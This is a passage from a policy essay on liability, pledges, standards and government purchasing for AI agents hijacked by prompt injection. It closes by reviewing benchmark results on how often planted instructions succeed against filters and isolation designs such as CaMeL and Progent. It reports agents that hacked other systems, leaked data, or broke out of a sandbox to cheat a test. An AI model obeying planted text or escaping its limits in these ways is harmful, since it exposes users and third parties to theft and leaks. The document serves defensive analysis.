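Even a developer that had taken "all possible care" would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Lanphear objects that the bill does not make clear what counts as a software defect. For prompt injection, it is unclear whether the defect is the model's susceptibility or only the absence of code to contain it. The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known vulnerabilities raises the same question.

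No clause in the bill deals with outside attackers. Planted text is a foreseeable risk, so the bill appears to cover hijacked agents, but the developer could still argue that the attacker was the legal cause of the loss. The bill would let a court infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. As Lanphear points out, it is hard to say what ordinarily happens with a system whose behaviour depends on its training, safeguards and prompts.

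A breach of a safety regulation would count as a defect. If a regulator required isolation, a victim could therefore prove a defect by showing that the agent was not isolated, without debating alternative designs. A developer that did isolate its agent could still be sued, because compliance would be only evidence in its favour.

The bill would direct most claims at the firms that can change an agent's architecture. A business would not be liable merely for licensing and using the agent, but it could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the agent, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Contract terms that waived rights or unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable, which would remove the obstacle Delta faced in its suit against CrowdStrike.

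The small company with the false invoice might still have no claim. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a company, but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A sole trader could apparently recover the $4,000, while an incorporated business with the same loss could not. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer".

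Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its present form and notes that uniform federal product liability rules would be unprecedented. But a discussion draft of another bill, the Trump America AI Act, has similar rules on design defects, financial harm and contract terms, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

### Liability for hacking by agents

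Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with agents that hack. To convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that this would be difficult to prove after the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know.

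The new bill would amend that statute. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley describing the target as products made in a "reckless kind of way". Recklessness would be much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable measures.

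If planted text made a coding agent break into another company's network, the bill could make the agent's developer liable. The bill would be less useful against a leak like EchoLeak, because Copilot opened only files it had permission to open. Isolation could count as a reasonable measure, but so could sandboxing the agent or training the model to refuse to hack.

### Liability despite reasonable care

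Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. As described, the draft would cover hijacked agents, unless the final text excludes losses caused by an outside attacker.

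Such a law would give developers a financial reason to use isolation without mentioning it. In the invented example from the negligence discussion, hijacked agents cost 50,000 users a total of $400,000 a year, and isolation would prevent $320,000 of that. Suppose isolation costs $300,000 in all, including $3 per user in lost usefulness. A strictly liable developer would then pay $380,000 with isolation, including $80,000 for the remaining attacks, or $400,000 without it. It would choose isolation, as a careful developer would under negligence law.

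If lost usefulness costs $4 a user, the developer would pay $430,000 with isolation and still $400,000 without it. It would leave isolation out, again as under negligence law, but it would compensate the victims. The developer would presumably recover the money through its prices, so the people who chose the more useful agent would pay for its risks. This is better for the job applicant, who never made that choice.

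Strict liability also relieves the judge of deciding whether isolation was worthwhile. The developer decides instead, knowing its own costs better, and it gains nothing from isolation that exists only on paper. But the developer bears the full cost of the harm only if every victim recovers in full. In the $3 case, about 94% would have to recover before isolation saved the developer money. Strict liability would make each claim easier to win, but many people would still not sue over small losses.

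Adding a safe harbour could lead the developer to buy isolation that costs more than the losses it prevents. If isolation protected the developer from all claims, the developer would pay $350,000 for it in the $4 case to avoid $400,000 in damages, although isolation prevents only $320,000 of losses. People whose losses it didn't prevent would again receive nothing. A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore has little reason to add a safe harbour.

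Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, supports a narrower form of strict liability. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he told senators the common law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but recommended strict liability when cyber incidents involving agents cause serious physical injury or death. For other damage, he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. Most losses from prompt injection would fall outside strict liability under his proposal.

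### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted two bills for legislators to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products under state law. It is the only one of these proposals that mentions prompt injection by name. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether its guardrails, refusals and output filters were reasonably robust against such attacks.

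Those are mostly model-level defences, so a developer with a well-trained model and a good filter could satisfy this factor without isolating anything. Other factors would favour isolation indirectly, including access controls, operating limits that the developer sets in advance, and approval for each action. The model bill also covers controls that exist but are impractical to use, so a developer could not rely on an approval step that users had learned to click through.

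The focus on the model is a problem for isolation because isolation usually depends on code that another firm writes around the model. That firm could share liability if its choices contributed to the harm, but only after a court had found the model defective. A court could consider every firm's precautions, so it might consider missing isolation, but the model developer would be an odd defendant when the mistake was connecting the model to a mailbox and a bank account. The text also does not define harm, so the economic loss rule could still bar a claim over a false invoice.

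The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Deployers would be exempt. A hijacked agent that shut down a power grid could meet this threshold, but one that leaked a mailbox could not. The firm that chose the agent's architecture would not be liable under this bill unless it was itself a frontier developer.

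| Proposal | When the developer is liable | Does it reach an agent hijacked by outside text? | Does it reward isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, poor warnings, broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Probably, though the developer may blame the attacker | Yes, where isolation is a reasonable alternative design |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable measures against hacking by an agent | Only if the hijacked agent hacks | Possibly, as one reasonable measure |
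| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by an agent, even despite reasonable care | Probably | Yes, to the extent that it prevents harm |
| Future of Life Institute product liability bill | A defective frontier model | Yes, mainly through guardrails and filters | Indirectly |
| Future of Life Institute catastrophic harm bill | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model, regardless of care | Only in a disaster | Hardly at all |

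### Objections

A rule against holding developers liable for third-party misuse would need an exception for prompt injection, or it would protect even a developer that took no precautions. Opponents of broader liability argue that it punishes developers for other people's crimes. Under a federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. This seems reasonable when a criminal buys a general-purpose tool and uses it to write threatening letters. In a prompt injection attack, however, the attacker is not the customer, and the developer decided what the agent could do after reading a stranger's message.

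Small firms have a stronger complaint, because one large loss is much more likely to bankrupt them. Under the AI LEAD Act, the business using the agent might then have to pay, so cautious customers would prefer large suppliers. The EU directive offers some relief to small makers of software components, because the manufacturer that builds in their software can agree not to seek reimbursement from them. In one respect, strict liability also burdens small firms less than a design rule would, since damages rise with the number of users while much of the engineering cost does not. In the invented example, losses average $8 a user whether the developer has 5,000 users or 50,000.

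According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment over earlier harm. This is unfair to developers, who cannot go back and isolate an agent they sold two years ago. Applying the new rules only to later sales or updates would remove this unfairness and keep the incentive to isolate agents.

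Developers might also turn to defensive design, adding warnings and approval requests that protect them in court without protecting users. Fathom raises a related concern, that a duty of reasonable care may hamper innovation without making people much safer. Defensive design is most likely where the law rewards visible precautions. Under strict liability, a pointless warning would reduce what the developer owes only if it shifted blame to the user. The developer might instead withdraw a useful feature, which would be regrettable if its benefits exceeded its risks. But withdrawing an agent is probably the right result if it is profitable only when strangers bear the losses it causes.

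Insurance could protect small developers from a ruinous judgment, but insurers would have trouble setting a price. Loss data are poor, and the same planted message could work on thousands of customers in one day, so the losses would not average out as car accidents do. A legislature could cap liability for each event, but some victims would then be only partly compensated. Insurers could also limit how much they cover and charge less for isolated agents. They would have more reason than most customers to pay for a code inspection. Without one, they would have to charge the same premium for agents that are isolated as for agents that are only described that way.

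## The case for pledges, voluntary standards and government purchasing

An insurer that charged less for isolated agents would change how developers build them without any new law. Large customers could do the same through their purchase contracts. Supporters of voluntary measures think this pressure, together with public pledges and technical standards, would produce safer agents than a statute that prescribes a design.

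Supporters of voluntary standards have a good argument in how quickly isolation designs have changed. Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. If a legislature had moved unusually fast and made it compulsory in 2024, developers would have had to build something that its own inventor disliked. In 2025 researchers pointed out a flaw in that design, and in 2026 others found leaks in CaMeL, the system meant to replace it. Firms would have spent those years complying with an outdated rule, and only another statute could have released them. A standards committee can publish a new edition, and because the standard is voluntary, a firm that already has a better design doesn't need to wait for it. This argument is weaker against a law that requires a result and leaves the design open.

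Engineers also know their products better than legislators do. The team behind a coding agent knows which documentation the agent needs and where a barrier would interfere little with its work. But a company can ignore what its engineers know. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in.

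### What a large customer can demand

A bank buying an AI office assistant for 20,000 employees could use its contract to bar the assistant from sending files to any address that appears only in an outsider's message, unless ordinary code or an employee has checked the address. The bank could also insist on running its own attacks against the assistant before paying, and refuse any cap on damages for a leak. These terms would work as well for installed software as for a purely web-based agent, which the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover. If researchers found a new kind of attack, the bank could ask for a term addressing it at renewal.

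Some buyers have professional reasons to be strict. An article on the legal research site LLRX notes that American lawyers' duty to protect clients' confidences covers leaks from hijacked agents as well as careless emails. It supposes that a law firm's defences stop 9,999 of every 10,000 planted instructions. If the firm receives 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. This assumes the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learned from each failure would do better. The article advises lawyers to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content, prefer agents that can only read, and prohibit agents from sending or deleting anything on their own. It also quotes a vendor's warning against using Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, for actions involving sensitive information. A firm that followed this advice would have to turn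 down many of the agents now on sale.

A bank can negotiate with a vendor, but a solo lawyer has to accept the standard terms or do without the product. Smaller customers benefit from the bank's demands only if the vendor sells everyone the same design. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has tried to help them with a list of questions to ask software vendors. CISA compares this to the public campaigns that taught Americans to judge car safety features. But car buyers could consult published crash tests, while a customer who asks whether an agent is isolated usually has only the vendor's answer to go on.

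### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 CISA persuaded 68 software makers to sign a public pledge. They promised to work for a year towards measurable progress on seven goals, according to CISA. Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge* names the goals, which in plain terms are:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password.
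2. Reduce the use of default passwords.
3. Reduce an entire class of vulnerability across the firm's products.
4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them.
6. Publish prompt and complete entries for the firm's flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
7. Make it easier for customers to gather evidence of an intrusion.

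None of these goals mentions AI agents, and only the third resembles isolation. A firm that requires its programmers to use parameterised queries removes SQL injection as a class, instead of fixing website forms one at a time. A developer could similarly use isolation to stop prompt injection from doing harm. But the firm chooses which class to work on, so a company that sells both databases and AI agents could meet the goal by reducing SQL injection and leave its agents unchanged. The seventh goal would help only after an attack.

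Signatories also decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it. CISA explains that they may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. This makes the pledge easy to sign, but it also makes the results hard to compare. Two firms could both report measurable progress even if one removed default passwords from every product and the other from only two.

Some firms did report their progress. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge* mentions an update that the security company Sophos gave its customers. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security firm Bugcrowd, credited Tenable, Trend Micro and Google for sharing their achievements, but judged that the pledge had had limited impact after six months because some signatories were not open about their progress. CISA collects the companies' accounts on its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page,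 where it calls the commitment a "good-faith effort" and states that it endorses none of the companies. Even a detailed report would not show whether the pledge caused the improvement, since firms that were already improving had the most reason to sign.

Jack Cable, who helped run the programme at CISA, told The Record that nobody expected companies to transform themselves overnight, but that the pledge had helped them make incremental improvements faster than before. He also discussed why officials would not remove signatories that fell behind. Keeping them on the list may encourage firms to join and to admit slow progress, but it also means that a buyer cannot tell from the list which firms have kept their promise.

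The leading officials who had built the programme, Cable, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, had all left CISA by the end of April 2025. The list of signatories still grew from the original 68 to more than 250, and then to 367 by June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) by Bright Defense, a security company. Bright Defense writes that buyers now use the list when they vet suppliers. This gives some support to the view that pledges work through customers, although buyers learn from the list only that a firm has signed.

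A pledge about agents could avoid some of these weaknesses if it required signatories to publish claims that outsiders could test. For example, each firm could list which of its agents read strangers' messages and can also send data out without ordinary code checking it. Researchers like those at Aim Labs could then try to prove the list wrong.

### The White House accord

The largest AI companies made a different set of promises on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord concerns "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

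Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee receive the reports. The wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* contains no commitment on how to build an agent, what permissions to give it or how to keep it from obeying instructions in untrusted text. The closest passage is a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which fits the Hugging Face break-in well. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, did not sign, and the promise fits EchoLeak poorly anyway because Copilot did not hack anything.

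The companies later agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

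The internal standards are the most promising way to get companies to adopt isolation. Each company writes its own, so OpenAI or Google could require a check before an agent that has read strangers' email sends files. An auditor could then test whether the agents met that standard. But a company could equally write a standard that covers only monitoring, and the auditor would have no reason to examine the architecture.

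Defenders of the accord see it as a beginning. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text allows for turning the four steps into law later. The article quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thinks the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. It adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

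When AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments in July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three years later, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and the next set of commitments was also voluntary. This suggests that legislators should not count on voluntary steps becoming binding, though it does not prove that the 2023 commitments took the place of a law, since Congress might have failed to act anyway.

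### What the standards and guidance recommend on privilege

Pledges need a technical standard so that signatories know what to build. Several bodies have written guidance on agents, but they mostly recommend least privilege without asking for privilege separation.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose lists of common flaws guide many security teams. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Goal hijacking, which includes prompt injection, comes first, followed by tool misuse and privilege abuse. OWASP recommends least privilege for an agent's tools, human approval for high-impact actions, and what it calls least agency, which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. For the invoice agent, least agency could mean paying only saved suppliers. The list sets no requirements that a developer could breach, so a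 customer who wants these protections has to write them into the contract as specific terms.

Security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published guidance in 2026 for organisations that use agents. In a passage quoted by LLRX, the agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and "prioritizing resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". This limits agents' privileges indirectly, because low-risk tasks need few permissions. The agencies also accept the premise of architectural isolation, since they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. But the guidance is addressed to deployers, such as an employer who can postpone buying an office assistant but cannot redesign it.

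The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that many American firms follow without being legally required to. In early 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage "industry-led technical standards and protocols", according to OODA Loop's *NIST agentic AI initiative looks to get handle on security*. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts: American participation in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

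So far this route has produced groundwork. In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation. Authorisation matters for least privilege, because a system must identify an agent before it can limit what that agent may do. It does not solve prompt injection, because a hijacked agent presents its own valid identity. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. In the draft itself, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin (2026) describes it as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. As of December 2026 NIST had no standard on isolation for firms to follow, which weakens the claim that voluntary standards move faster than law.

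American agencies moved quickly on the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had revealed. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described voluntary guidance from October as the government's most detailed yet on securing the sandboxes where developers test models. That month, NIST, NSA and CISA also set out ten practices, starting with technical controls, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They told readers to expect new technical solutions to change the details, a caveat that would be hard to write into a statute.

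Those ten practices concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The three agencies define "uninstructed" to exclude anything an adversary directed the agent to do. The definition would cover an agent that broke out of its sandbox to cheat on a test, but not one that emailed a payroll file to a stranger because an attacker had planted an instruction in its input, even though the user would not expect that either.

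### The government as a customer

The federal government buys so much software that its purchasing terms can influence products sold to everyone. The Stop Rogue AI Act would use this influence. NIST would have a year after enactment to write standards for agents, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors. This duty on contractors is firmer than the push Sabin describes.

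On privilege, the bill would have NIST explain how an organisation can allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time. The standards would also cover a continuous inventory of agents, proof of who built and operates each one, real-time monitoring and tamper-proof logs. Most of this helps an organisation find agents it did not know about. It would have done little against EchoLeak, because the employer knew it had Copilot and the data leaked in a single answer. Revoking Copilot's access after a monitor noticed the leak would not have brought the data back. Denying access in advance is more useful, and NIST could decide that an agent should lose access to private files once it has read a stranger's message.

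The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Their endorsement shows that parts of the industry accept such standards, but it also reflects what they sell. Infoblox, for example, is in the business of managing the domain name system, the internet's address book, for companies, and it praised the idea of discovering agents through that system. Firms that sell monitoring have less reason to lobby for an architecture that would make some monitoring unnecessary.

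A president can change what agencies buy without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports. A similar order could tell agencies to buy only agents that keep untrusted data away from powerful tools. Isolation would probably be easier to specify in a contract than objectivity, because a buyer can inspect the code between a model and its tools.

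An administration can withdraw purchasing rules set by its predecessor, and sometimes it withdraws its own. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a written statement from software makers that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it rescinded that instruction and left each agency to decide what to ask for. A developer considering an expensive new architecture may reasonably wait to see whether a purchasing rule lasts.

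The effect of a purchasing rule also depends on which document it cites. A 2026 bill led by Representative Ted Lieu would make agencies use NIST's AI risk management framework, according to Pub K Group's *Federal Agencies Would Use NIST’s AI Guidelines Under Bipartisan House Bill*. But that framework organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and a House task force wrote that it "is not a standards document", FedScoop reports. A contractor could follow it faithfully and still give one model access to both a mailbox and a bank account, so a purchasing rule would have to specify the protection it requires.

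Even a precise purchasing rule might not protect private customers. Microsoft already sells separate government editions of its office software, so a vendor could isolate the agent it sells to agencies and leave the commercial version unchanged. It would be more likely to isolate both if maintaining two architectures were a bigger burden than making the commercial agent less useful.

### Signing without complying

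Critics of these measures object that a firm can sign, enjoy the publicity and change nothing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. CISA's experience partly supports the objection, since signatories that reported nothing stayed on the list.

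Contracts are the best reply. If a vendor promises a bank an isolated assistant and delivers something else, the bank can sue for breach without proving carelessness, and the economic loss rule does not bar the claim. The bank can also withhold payment or cancel, which may worry the vendor more than a lawsuit. These remedies belong to customers who negotiated the promise. A job applicant whose medical details leaked from the bank's mailbox usually could not enforce that promise, and neither could a small company that bought the same assistant on standard terms.

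Reputation could protect those people too, because a vendor known for leaks loses customers of every size. But customers have to learn of the leaks first. When a hijacked agent hides what it has done, as in EchoLeak, the victim may never connect the loss with the product. CISA could increase the reputational pressure by naming signatories that make no progress, though fewer firms might then sign.

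Finally, breaking a public promise may be unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the American law against deceptive business practices, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that it can hold companies to commitments like those in the White House accord. News reports on 30 September said that the commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, covering safety controls on agents among other things. The companies had signed the accord only the day before, so the investigation almost certainly did not concern a breach of it.

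Deception law works best against a definite claim. If a company advertises that its agent never lets a stranger's email trigger a payment, one successful attack may show that the claim was false. A promise of good-faith effort or robust internal controls is much harder to prove false. The threat of enforcement therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words. A developer that promises nothing about isolation can't be accused of breaking a promise, and the invoice company's $4,000 is no safer with that developer than before.

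## Does isolation stop attacks, and what does it cost?

The developer of the invoice agent relied on training and a filter. In deciding whether to accept that, a regulator, court or customer should consider how often such defences fail, how much protection isolation would have added, and what drawbacks it would have had.

Researchers test isolation by giving agents ordinary tasks and planting instructions in the material they read. They record the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

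### How well models resist without isolation

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of twelve model-level defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The earlier figures came from fixed attacks written before the defences existed, so they were weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who studied them. One of the twelve was Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to ignore planted commands, and adapted attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time.

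An attacker can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on coding tasks with an automated attacker that adapted its messages. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would almost always have succeeded within a hundred, so the model seems to have resisted the attack in some cases however often the attacker tried.

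Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew on a large public competition to attack agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants made over 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios and beat all 13 models, including leading systems with defences in place. The number of successful attacks does not show how often a typical attempt worked.

Newer models resist simple attacks much better than older ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used the standard attack from AgentDojo, a common test for agents, on models with no added defence. It succeeded in about 59% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and in 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

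But the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Hu and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 10.0% of cases when it worked with customer records and financial data, and in 97.0% when the attack was in a bug report that the agent had to act on. A bug report normally contains instructions for the agent, so an extra request looks like part of the job. A model's size and age are also poor guides to how well it resists attacks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against both the small GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

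Resistance is improving, and attacks may well succeed less often against the best models on sale in December 2026, which are newer than nearly all of these. But resistance does not yet seem to be improving enough to make a mandate unnecessary. If an attacker sends one message to 10,000 mailboxes, a 0.3% success rate would get them into about 30. A developer could make a good case against a mandate by showing a rate close to zero after hundreds of adapted attempts, in coding as well as in simpler work, but none of these figures comes close to that.

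Better training cannot provide a guarantee either, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux*. Suppose an agent reads two documents with the same wording, one by a manager who is authorised to order a payment and one by a stranger who is not. A defence that applies a fixed rule to the words alone must treat both documents alike, so it either pays the stranger or refuses the manager. Telling them apart requires a reliable record, kept outside the model, of who wrote what. A model could still make such mistakes very rarely.

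### Assistants with separate tools

AgentDojo gives an agent separate tools for jobs such as sending email, paying bills and posting messages on Slack. It has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. CaMeL, the system that tracks where each value came from, completed 77% of the tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it aims to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues cite these results, which CaMeL's own designers obtained using OpenAI's o3. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

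CaMeL lost much more utility with a weaker model. Hu and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that attack success fell from 41.5% to zero, but utility fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. They allowed three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten, which explains part of the loss, but CaMeL's designers had also reported utility of only about 35%. The loss is probably larger with weaker models because the privileged model has to write a correct program before it sees any of the data, and stronger models are better at that. If so, the loss should shrink as models improve.

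All of these tests used fixed attacks, which had also made the earlier model-level defences look strong. Ma and colleagues instead built AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each attack six times. After each version, the model receives only the number of times that version worked. On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the attacks' success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against the PIGuard filter and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. These filters look for text that reads like a command, and many of the rewritten attacks read like ordinary data.

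Designs that restrict what the agent can do resisted attacks better. Rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the task needs. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall.

Filters also reduced utility. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, cut it by a quarter to a half on every model because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model, PIGuard lowered utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. CaMeL reduced utility more than any other defence on four of the five main models, but Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. A developer who chooses a filter over isolation to keep the agent useful may therefore end up with a less useful and less secure agent.

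Narisetty and colleagues tested an attack on Progent's weakest part, the language model that writes its rules from the user's request and can revise them as the agent works. Planted text might persuade that model to permit more. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attack on the rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6%. But utility fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Utility on Slack tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, while banking tasks were unaffected.

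This result is encouraging for isolation, but the evidence is weak. The researchers work for a company that builds tools of this kind, and they acknowledge that their attack may have been poor. They used a single template and eight tasks from each of three groups.

Isolation did not reduce the performance of two simple agents with narrower jobs. Jacob and colleagues tested a design in which the model that reads untrusted data can pass on only numbers and fixed choices. Their shopping agent fully met 21.8% of 500 requests without isolation and 22.4% with it, while the success rate of attacks planted in reviews fell from 31.7% to zero. Their calendar agent arranged 90 of 100 meetings without isolation and 91 with it, while the success rate of attempts to extract private details from the calendar fell from 63% to zero.

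Both agents were demonstrations, and each faced only one fixed attack. But rewording the attack should not change the zero results, because no text from a reviewer or correspondent reaches the acting model.

### Agents that fix bugs

The same design reduced performance much more when the agent needed a stranger's explanation. With GPT-5.2, Jacob and colleagues' agent fixed 68.3% of 180 real software bugs when it could read the bug reports, but only 45.0% when the reading model alone could see them. They point out that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, scored 48.0% on the same collection of bugs. A customer in 2026 would compare the isolated agent with its current competitors, though, and it would fix about a third fewer bugs than they would. The design also took considerable trial and error on 52 other bugs, and a small developer might struggle to do that much engineering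 work.

Hu and colleagues avoided the loss by letting the reading model send hints of up to 100 characters. The two studies share three researchers and used different selections of bugs from the same collection, so a rough comparison is fair.

| Design, with GPT-5.2 | Bugs fixed | Attack success (fixed attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues: undefended | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Jacob and colleagues: only numbers and fixed choices pass | 45.0% | 0.0% |
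| Hu and colleagues: undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues: nothing passes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues: short written hints pass | 62.5% | 0.0% |

With hints, the agent was as useful as an undefended one, for about twice the running cost. But Hu and colleagues then optimised an attack to fit inside a hint, and the acting model carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of 232 runs, or 4.7%. They repeated those 11 runs five times each without another success, which suggests that the attack had succeeded by chance. An attacker can still submit many bug reports and wait for one to succeed the same way. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through.

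In AgentDojo, average utility was slightly higher with hints than without any defence, but utility on Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

Isolating a bug-fixing agent therefore gives it protection that does not depend on the attacker's wording, but the developer loses a third of the fixes. Without isolation, a clever attack will sometimes succeed.

### Agents that work through a command line

The most serious evidence against isolation comes from agents with one all-purpose tool. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 software tasks and access to a command line, where an agent can type any command a programmer could. They planted 56 kinds of attack in files, program output and other material the agents would read. Without any defence, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

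They then tested adapted versions of two controls, Progent and CaMeL, on five models, with 200 combinations of task and attack for each. Progent is designed for separate tools, so they changed it to split each typed command into parts and check those against a list. CaMeL replaces the agent's whole program. They kept only its central principle, that the system fixes a policy before the agent reads untrusted data, and used that policy to check commands.

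| Model | Attack success: undefended | CaMeL-style | Progent | Utility: undefended | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
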